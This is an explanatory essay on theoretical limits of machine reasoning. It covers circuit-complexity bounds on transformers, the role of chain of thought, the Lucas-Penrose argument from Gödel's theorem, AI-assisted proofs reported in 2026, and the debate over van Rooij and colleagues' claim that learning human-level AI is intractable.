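A transformer represents each token of text as a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed number of layers. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, with the most weight on those that score as most relevant. A small network then processes each result separately. Parallel chips can process all the tokens in a layer at once, which makes transformers fast to train. A longer prompt adds parallel work within each layer but no more layers, so GPT-3 always has 96 sequential stages in which to work out its next token.

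Computer scientists measure this kind of limit with circuits made of simple logic gates. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ (pronounced "T C zero") is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their size grows no faster than a polynomial. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. All except NOT may take any number of inputs.

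Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that each number inside the network has a bit length proportional to the logarithm of the input length. The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit. The hardest part is adding one term per token, which circuits with majority gates can do in constant depth. Because the number of layers is fixed, the circuit for the whole network also has constant depth.

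TC⁰ contains parity, which low-order perceptrons cannot compute, and the multiplication of long numbers. But most computer scientists believe that it leaves out many problems an ordinary program solves easily, such as deciding whether a driver can get from one place to another through a network of one-way streets, or following five cups through a long list of shuffles to say where each one ends up. Nobody has proved that these problems lie outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that it is still open whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If the two were equal, we would no longer know of any limit of this sort on a single pass.

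Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their theorem applies only to exact solutions and to inputs above some unknown length, and that it doesn't cover a transformer that reads its own earlier output. Still, they speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and that this might be an inherent weakness of training ever larger models. That speculation goes beyond the theorem, which covers only one pass through one design.

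### Composing two facts

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) chose a task closer to everyday use. A prompt states that Alan Turing was born in London and that London is in the UK, among many similar facts, and then asks in which country Turing was born. To answer, a model must compose two functions, one from people to cities and one from cities to countries. Peng and colleagues proved that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably when the lists of facts are long enough.

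Their proof imagines three people. Grace knows where everyone was born, Faye knows which country each city is in, and Xavier has to answer the question about Turing. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace only needs to send the name of one city, but Faye doesn't know which city matters, so she has to send her entire list. If there are n cities and each could be in any of n countries, her list takes n log₂ n bits.

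An attention layer has the same problem. All that reaches the final token from Faye's part of the prompt is a set of weighted sums, which hold H(d + 1)p bits. Here H is the number of attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel), d is how many numbers each head outputs, and p is the number of bits in each. The layer must therefore get some questions wrong if

n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

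A layer in GPT-3 has 96 heads that output 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, the right-hand side comes to about 198,000, so the theorem applies once the lists have more than about 14,400 entries. If the lists are twice that long and filled in at random, the proof guarantees an error rate of at least 18 per cent.

The theorem applies only to a single layer, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. With two layers, the first can find London and the second can find the UK. They suspected that deeper models have the same weakness, and gave examples from January 2024. In one, GPT-4 was told that Jan was born a year after Nancy and that Nancy was seven years older than John, and it put the gap between Jan and John at eight years instead of six. The theorem can't explain this mistake, because a prompt with two facts falls far short of 14,400 entries. For models with any fixed number of layers,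 Peng and colleagues relied on unproved conjectures like those behind the TC⁰ results, and they called such results "mere warnings".

### Multiplication in 2023

The best-known experiments on these limits date from the first half of 2023. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about picking numbers from a list. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT 55 per cent. Accuracy fell to almost zero as the numbers got longer.

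Dziri and colleagues then gave GPT-3 extra training on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with their answers. The model became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data, but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on worked solutions, and in a $50,000 run that continued long after the scores had levelled off. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data, 82 per cent of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of carrying out the procedure.

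That was a fair reading of the models they tested. They also concluded more broadly that producing text one token at a time is a fundamental handicap that step-by-step instructions cannot fix. They supported this with an argument that errors must pile up over many steps, but they had no theorem proving that transformers cannot multiply. They noted that all their tasks lie within what transformers can express, and that they lacked the money and access to push the largest models further.

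### What changes when a model writes out its steps

In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Early users asked for it in the prompt. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models that write long chains by default.

In the cups example, a model working in a single pass has to get from the full list of shuffles to the final arrangement in a fixed number of stages. With a chain of thought, it writes down the arrangement after the first shuffle, that text becomes part of the input, and the whole network runs again. To write each new arrangement, the model needs only the latest one and the next shuffle, which a few layers can handle easily. A longer list of shuffles produces a longer chain, and so more successive stages. A 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens has about 96,000 stages available instead of 96. The network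 is the same, but the proof applies to a fixed number of runs, and the number now grows with the list.

How much extra power the model gains depends on how many tokens it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out much of this relationship in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta adds later results. In the table, n is the length of the input.

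| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as following the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

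The proof for the fourth row shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records one step of the machine: the symbol it wrote, the direction it moved and its new state. To continue, the transformer needs the symbol at the machine's current position. It adds up all past moves to get the position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and copies the symbol from that token.

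These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Several of the proofs also use a simplified form of attention, and all of them let the text grow as long as necessary, while a real model can take in only a limited amount at once. Still, they refute the idea that the limits on a single pass apply to transformers in general.

### How many steps, and why multiplication was hard

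Later, in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved minimum lengths for the chains of thought needed for a range of tasks. For parity and multiplication, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the input's length. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves the same result for three other tasks, including finding a route through a network, using a model that limits how much information attention can carry.

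These bounds rest on idealizations that can make the model weaker than a real transformer. In hard attention, each head picks out a single token, whereas real attention can average over thousands. A real transformer might therefore manage with fewer steps than the proofs require, but in practice it seldom does. Amiri and colleagues point to evidence that trained transformers need written steps even for parity and multiplication, which are both in TC⁰ and so should be possible in one pass.

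Transformers' trouble with multiplication seems to lie in training. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a transformer that had learned to multiply without writing out its steps. It had learned to connect distant digits, which long multiplication requires. Ordinary training doesn't push a model towards those connections, but a modified training method did. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) goes further and attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line. A network that lays out the products of the digits in a grid and applies the same local rule repeatedly needs only 321 parameters to do long multiplication. The paper argues that researchers should have asked what multiplication requires instead of why transformers fail at it.

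Written steps also make the task easier to learn. A model that answers directly has to store something like a multiplication table for large numbers. According to *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), the memory needed for this grows with the square of the number of digits, while a model that writes its steps needs about the same small amount of memory for numbers of any length.

### How current models do

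Models that answer without reasoning first are still bad at multiplication. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that these models handled addition very well, but none scored above 60 per cent on multiplication or division, on a measure based on the size of the error. Reasoning models did much better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes the largest single improvement on numerical tasks to reasoning models. However, Google's Gemini did worse on some of the tasks at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, despite using 21 times as many tokens.

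A model with access to a programming tool can avoid the limit on long multiplication that *Faith and Fate* described. It writes a line of code, and an ordinary program multiplies the numbers exactly. The model still has to work out which numbers to multiply, so it can get a word problem wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers depend on the written chain to get the answer, using a version of the cup problem with 60 possible outcomes. If the standard conjectures hold, no constant-depth circuit can do better on long lists than guessing, which is right one time in 60. Small transformers trained to write out each arrangement solved every length tested, up to 128 shuffles. When He and colleagues erased the chain just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing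 the chain lowered the accuracy of publicly available reasoning models by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing them.

The mathematics results show how heavily those models rely on their chains of thought, but not that the problems are impossible without them. Nobody knows how well a model could do on competition problems in a single pass, and single-pass ability is rising. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take people. It finds that the length of task models can manage without written reasoning has been doubling about half as fast as the length of software task they can manage with it, which an earlier estimate found to double every 182 days. Redwood Research attributes most of the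 gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

### What remains impossible

A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, and no perceptron of fixed order can recognise connected figures on grids of every size. A single attention layer cannot reliably compose functions when the lists defining them are too long for its heads. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, an ordinary program can quickly solve some problems that every transformer gets wrong in a single pass once the input is long enough. More training data cannot change that, and a model with more layers may handle longer inputs but will still fail at some length.

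These limits matter most where a model has to answer immediately, or where its developer caps the length of the chain to save money. They also mean that a transformer cannot reason through many steps on such problems without passing its intermediate results through some kind of chain. But He and colleagues stress that their theorems do not require the chain to be readable by people or to show accurately how the model reached its answer.

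## Gödel's theorem and the claim that machines cannot match mathematicians

The theorems about perceptrons and transformers each concern one design, so they may not apply to a different machine. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine of any design can match the human mind. His argument used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

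### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and exact rules for deriving other statements from them. A proof in such a system is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). A computer can check the list line by line. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

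Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936, applies to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. For every such system, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

Gödel gave each statement and each proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He then constructed a statement G that amounts to "F contains no proof of G". Suppose F proved G. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, and F includes enough arithmetic to carry it out, so F would also prove that a proof of G exists. That is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore contains no proof of G, which makes G true.

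This reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, G is true. F can prove that conditional too, so following the reasoning doesn't by itself show a person a truth that F cannot prove. A consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Adding G to the axioms doesn't remove this limit, since the larger system has a Gödel statement of its own.

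### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas and Penrose each gave several versions of the argument, with a common core:

1. Suppose that a machine can prove exactly the mathematical statements that a human mathematician can prove.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so these statements are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. The mathematician is consistent, so F is consistent.
4. She can know that F is consistent.
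5. She can therefore conclude that G, the Gödel statement for F, is true.
6. F cannot prove G, so neither can the machine.
7. She can prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step.

Nobody disputes the mathematics in steps 5 and 6. The argument depends on steps 2, 3 and 4.

Alan Turing had answered an early form of this argument, which he called the mathematical objection, in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He accepted that any given machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all. He had proved a closely related result himself, that no program can solve the halting problem. But he pointed out that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that catching one machine in an error does not show that a person can beat every machine, since another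 may be cleverer.

Turing's first point matters most. If some program could reproduce a mathematician's reasoning, then Gödel's theorem applies to her as well. As long as she is consistent, there are truths of arithmetic that she can never prove. The theorem alone therefore cannot separate people from machines. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it and be right, but that does not make Lucas a worse thinker.

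### Whether mathematicians are consistent

Mathematicians have trusted inconsistent systems before. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms on which Gottlob Frege had tried to base arithmetic. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so if F is inconsistent, it proves G and the argument fails.

Lucas replied that people are fallible but not inconsistent in this sense, because they withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm anything. That is true of a machine that derives everything it can from fixed axioms, but engineers can also build a machine that withdraws claims. Turing had said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

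Penrose answered that mathematicians' errors are slips they can correct, and that the argument concerns what they could establish in principle, by standards they regard as unassailable. This assumes an idealized mathematician with unlimited time and care. A fair comparison would have to give the machine the same advantages and count only the claims it would keep after unlimited checking.

### Whether anyone can know that the machine is consistent

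The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the most damaging criticism in 1960. To assert G, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and there is no reason to think she could find that out if F is complicated enough to match everything she can prove. In a 1990s review of *Shadows of the Mind*, Putnam added that a program that simulates a mathematician might be too long for anyone to understand. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Lucas had shown at most that either no machine can prove everything a mathematician can, or one can but she is unable to find out which one it is. Gödel had drawn a similar either-or conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He leaned towards the view that the mind surpasses every machine, but did not think his theorem proved it.

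Recent experience with proof checkers supports Putnam. A small program called the kernel checks formal proofs written in the language Lean. Experts designed it to accept only valid proofs, but *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people using powerful AI models found a spate of bugs in the kernel and in other checkers during 2026. Breitner responded by building con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) notes that this proof holds only relative to set theory, so anyone who relies on it has to take the consistency of set theory on trust. If experts can do no better for a small program written for the purpose, nobody is likely to prove the consistency of a machine that reproduces all of a mathematician's reasoning.

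Penrose thought it implausible that mathematicians follow a procedure whose soundness they cannot know. One of his reasons was that natural selection could hardly have produced a procedure for advanced mathematics, which was of no use to our ancestors. He also argued that if engineers built a robot mathematician by having it learn, they would know the rules by which it learned. But they could know those rules without knowing whether the robot's conclusions were consistent. The developers of a language model have the whole training program and still cannot tell from it whether the model will contradict itself.

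In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose also tried to make the argument without a separate proof of consistency. The mathematician supposes that she is F. She trusts her own reasoning, so she trusts F, and also F′, the system she gets by adding this supposition to F. She therefore accepts the Gödel statement for F′. But F′ should be able to prove everything she can conclude from the supposition, and it cannot prove its own Gödel statement. Penrose took the contradiction to show that she is not F.

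The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction came from a different assumption, that the mathematician knows her own reasoning is sound. He showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a machine. Penrose answered that she needs to trust her reasoning only about a restricted class of statements about numbers. The logician Solomon Feferman found several technical errors in the book. He thought Penrose could repair them, and he shared Penrose's doubts that the mind is a computer, but he said the argument from Gödel's theorem did not strengthen those doubts.

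### Whether the machine is one fixed system

Feferman also objected to the second step, arguing that Lucas and Penrose too easily equate a machine that models how a mathematician thinks with a formal system that generates her theorems. Mathematicians do not find theorems by working through the consequences of fixed axioms, and a machine need not do so either.

The argument still applies to a machine that learns, provided it runs without outside input, because another program can list everything it will ever assert. Real systems do receive outside input, such as new data, corrections and suggestions from people, so no single system F describes them permanently. The argument is even harder to apply to a machine that can withdraw its claims. In 1965 Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied machines that may keep changing their answers as long as they eventually settle on one. The statements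 such a machine settles on can form a set that no program could list, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to such a set.

A program can even imitate the step that impressed Lucas by adding a system's Gödel statement to it as an axiom, then repeating the process with the resulting system. Turing studied such sequences of systems in his doctoral thesis in the 1930s. Lucas could correctly reply that the program as a whole has a Gödel statement too, but he would then have to show that people can keep going after every such program stops, and nobody has shown this.

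Penrose took the argument to be sound and concluded that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this physics operates through quantum effects in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such effects would die out in a warm brain in less than a trillionth of a second, far too soon to influence a nerve cell. Hameroff and colleagues disputed the calculation. Penrose's proposal also depends on a theory of physics that does not yet exist.

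### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use Gödel's construction for a narrower purpose. They do not try to separate people from all machines. They prove that no AI system can have all of these properties at once:

- **Accuracy.** The system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trust.** Some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
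- **Human-level reasoning.** Whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system A judges whether programs always stop. Somebody writes a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A answers that the program stops, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops immediately. An accurate A cannot answer that the program stops, because that answer would make itself false. A must therefore answer something else, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can thus prove that the program stops, even though A can never give that answer.

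This version assumes that A always finishes and gives the same answer every time. In the full proof, the program examines a record of one of A's runs instead of running A, so the proof also covers systems that behave randomly or never finish. Panigrahy and Sharan prove the same result for planning and for finding a route through a network. They also find a similar limit on calibrated systems, whose stated probabilities match how often they turn out to be right.

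The property a real system could most easily give up is human-level reasoning as the paper defines it. A system could outdo every mathematician on every problem anyone has ever posed and still not count as human-level, because it would fail on a program built around its own answers. People have the same weakness. If a program runs forever when a mathematician called Alice predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise, Alice cannot correctly predict that it will stop, but a colleague who knows she will stay silent can.

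Language models make mistakes, so they lack the accuracy property. Trusting A less would not help it with the program, because what people assume about A does not affect its answers. But people can still use a system they do not trust if they check its output. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser versions of all three properties may be compatible and still useful in practice.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) extends Gödel's theorem to security mechanisms, AI systems, legal systems and economic models, and concludes that each has at least one theorem it cannot produce. The draft assumes that a program can always decide whether a statement is derivable, because it can list all the derivations. Such a search will find a derivation if one exists, but otherwise it may never end.

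### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

Penrose thought that mathematical insight depends on a kind of understanding no computer has. If so, one would expect computers to be poor at original mathematics, and for decades they were. In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved several of the field's most famous problems.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased version of the company's model Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in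 August, but improved on a longstanding result about the minimum share of zeros that lie on the line.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof made with Claude. He had wanted to adapt Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler, related problem. That argument relies on functions with repeated zeros at the same point, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that the chain should be about √X steps long for a sum over the numbers up to X, an idea that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. By Alpöge's account, Claude was far ahead near the end.

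The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it. They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. An inventive but fallible system had produced the proof, but much simpler programs had checked it, so nobody had to trust Claude or Alpöge.

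In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed the conjecture in 2009. The result means that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

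On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space that can be continuously deformed into the four-dimensional sphere can also be deformed into it smoothly, without creases or corners. The model constructed a space that matches the sphere in the first way but not in the second. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), OpenAI's six papers also show that there are infinitely many such spaces. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that the model found two routes to the result, one of which the Lean proof covers. The other route uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich.

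In September OpenAI's internal model also settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The company released hundreds more results in October. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that five colours are not enough to paint the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always differ in colour.

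### How the results bear on the argument

None of this contradicts Gödel's theorem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in a formal system, and if that system is consistent, it has a Gödel statement that neither a person nor a machine can prove within it. Gödel showed that some statements of arithmetic cannot be proved in a given system, but not that these include the problems mathematicians care about. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be provable.

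The results do not refute Lucas and Penrose's formal conclusion either, because a machine could settle every open problem in mathematics and still be unable to prove its own Gödel statement. That conclusion has to be judged on its premises, and it fails mainly because nobody has given a reason to think a mathematician could know that the relevant system is consistent. The results do refute the practical conclusion many people drew, that machines cannot do creative mathematics. If the human mind has some ability that no computer can reproduce, a machine did not need it to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

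Alpöge chose the approach and guided Claude for months, and part of OpenAI's work on the Poincaré conjecture built on Morrison's. One could object that people therefore did the creative part, but human mathematicians also build on each other's ideas, and guidance does not explain the October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that most of those results came from a single prompt.

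De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight and that these proofs do not. This objection is reasonable for the Riemann hypothesis, since a version in ordinary mathematical prose would run to about 60,000 pages, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide for human readers, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. However, De Toffoli and Duede's objection is about what readers gain from a proof, not about what a machine can prove, which is the subject of Lucas and Penrose's argument.

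Less than a week after the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, because no AI has come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026) tells the story in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* as an example of moving goalposts. Even if the researcher is right, this shows only that no AI has done it yet, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that none could. Very few human mathematicians have posed a question that good either.

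## Two arguments that learning from data cannot produce human-level AI

Lucas and Penrose's argument applies however a machine's program is produced. Developers now produce these programs by training networks on data, and two groups of researchers argue that this method cannot lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the same range of problems as a person. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that a suitable program exists, but say that finding it would take an astronomical amount of time. Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that nobody could ever obtain a good enough mathematical model of the mind.

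### A proof about learning to behave like a person

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s, described by a string of n bits, with something a person did in it. Ingenia draws the examples from D, the distribution of human behaviour across situations. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set a person might show in situation s, so a program that picked behaviours at random would be right with probability |Bₛ|/|B|.

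The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The program has to pick a human behaviour more often than chance, by a margin of ε(n), and Ingenia only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both numbers can be small, but they must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n as situations get longer. For example, a margin of 1/n³ would be large enough, but 1/2ⁿ would not.

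To show that this problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction, which is a proof that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. The other problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs (x, y), in which x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

- some fast program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x;
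- no program of at most k bits, fast or slow, is right with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For long strings this is hardly better than tossing a coin.

The task is to say which case holds. The two cases are very different, but telling them apart is hard because the perfect program may be one of a vast number of candidates. If k is 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of that length to try. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

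Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings x as situations and the bits y as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run Ingenia's method on examples from the source, and test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

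If a perfect program exists, each run has a chance of at least δ of finding a program that does better than a coin flip. Even if δ is only one per cent, the chance that a thousand runs all fail is less than 1 in 20,000. If no program beats a coin flip, no number of runs will produce one, and testing on enough fresh examples will expose any that scored well by luck. Every step is fast, so the procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If no procedure can do that, Ingenia's method cannot exist.

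Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on how hard it is to build human-like AI in reality. Ingenia has data without errors or bias, can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet, and is guaranteed that a suitable program exists. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so a task that is infeasible for Ingenia should be infeasible for them too. Van Rooij and colleagues, who call existing systems "decoys", conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even to have one full human capacity such as language.

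### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

An impossibility result for an idealized task carries over to the real one only if the idealization has not made the task harder. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the idealization in van Rooij and colleagues' proof does make it harder. They introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples in a reasonable time. The reduction depends on this because it gives Ingenia's method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method that could learn human behaviour but not arbitrary data would be no use for Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not lead to a contradiction.

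Arbitrary data can be very hard to learn from, as a cipher shows. Suppose y is one bit of the output when a good cipher encrypts x with a secret key. A short program containing the key predicts y perfectly, but nobody knows a practical way to find the key from examples. Nobody could learn human behaviour if it were like this, but it is full of regularities. For example, people mostly speak in grammatical sentences, and chess players make legal moves.

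If the usual assumptions about hard problems are right, the proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some source of data. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn. To rule out human-like AI, van Rooij and colleagues would need to show that human behaviour is a source on which every fast method fails. Guerzhoy compares their argument to declaring a particular puzzle hopeless because some puzzles in its class are very hard.

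The proof would also rule out things that computers already do. The mathematics does not depend on s being a situation and b a human response, so s could be a photograph and b its label. The proof would then imply that computers cannot learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Neural networks have done this well since 2012. The proof would even imply that computers cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which only requires averaging the pixels.

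Guerzhoy considers two ways to repair the proof. One is to define human behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is hard, but nobody has such a definition. The other is to find some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as arbitrary data. People can follow algorithms, for instance, so perhaps their behaviour includes the output of every algorithm. But they have little working memory and do long calculations on paper, and if the data include what they write down, the algorithm becomes much easier to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as the key to a code, the task is impossible but uninteresting, because another person could not predict the coded message either.

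### No free lunch and inductive bias

The distinction between arbitrary and structured data also explains the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996 and which people sometimes cite as a limit on machine learning. They state that all learning algorithms do equally well on inputs they have not seen, on average across every pattern the data could follow.

For example, suppose there are three inputs, each labeled 0 or 1. A learner is given the first two labels and has to guess the third. Of the eight ways to label the three inputs, two match the labels it was given, one with a 0 for the third input and one with a 1. If all eight are equally likely, every guessing strategy is right half the time.

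The theorem is correct, but real-world patterns are not drawn at random from all the possible ones. Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, warns students against confusing "no algorithm is best for every problem" with "no better algorithm exists for my problem". A learner's inductive bias is its preference, before it sees any data, for some kinds of pattern over others. The learner does better than chance when this bias favours the kinds of pattern in its data. The network that did well on ImageNet in 2012 was a convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detectors across the whole picture, so an edge detector learned in one corner works everywhere else. This helps with photographs because objects can appear anywhere in them, but it would not help if the pixels were scrambled.

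Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem in one respect. Most of the patterns in Wolpert's average have no short description, whereas Ingenia knows that a short program fits the data. A general preference for short programs would therefore not be enough for Ingenia to succeed, because finding the right one could still take too long. A more specific bias might be enough. We may never discover the right inductive bias for human-level AI, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, but no theorem proves that we won't.

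Evolution produced human-level cognition. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if no physical process could feasibly produce beings that use language, then their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident. The alternative is that P = NP, in which case the supposedly hard problems are not hard. Evolution's success counts against the claim in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". It is weaker evidence about machine learning, since evolution did not work from a record of human behaviour and had a whole planet and billions of years.

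### How van Rooij and colleagues explain success

Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In the closest thing to a reply in the debate, van Rooij emphasizes that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. The cipher meets that condition, so that restriction does not exclude the data that cause the problem.

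In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), van Rooij and Guest presented the theorem as established and did not discuss the objection. They write that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI, and warn psychologists against using AI systems as stand-ins for human participants. Some of their advice does not depend on the theorem. They point out that a tide table can predict the tides without explaining them, and that a program that predicts what people do may likewise explain nothing about how they think. This would be true even if the program's predictions were perfect.

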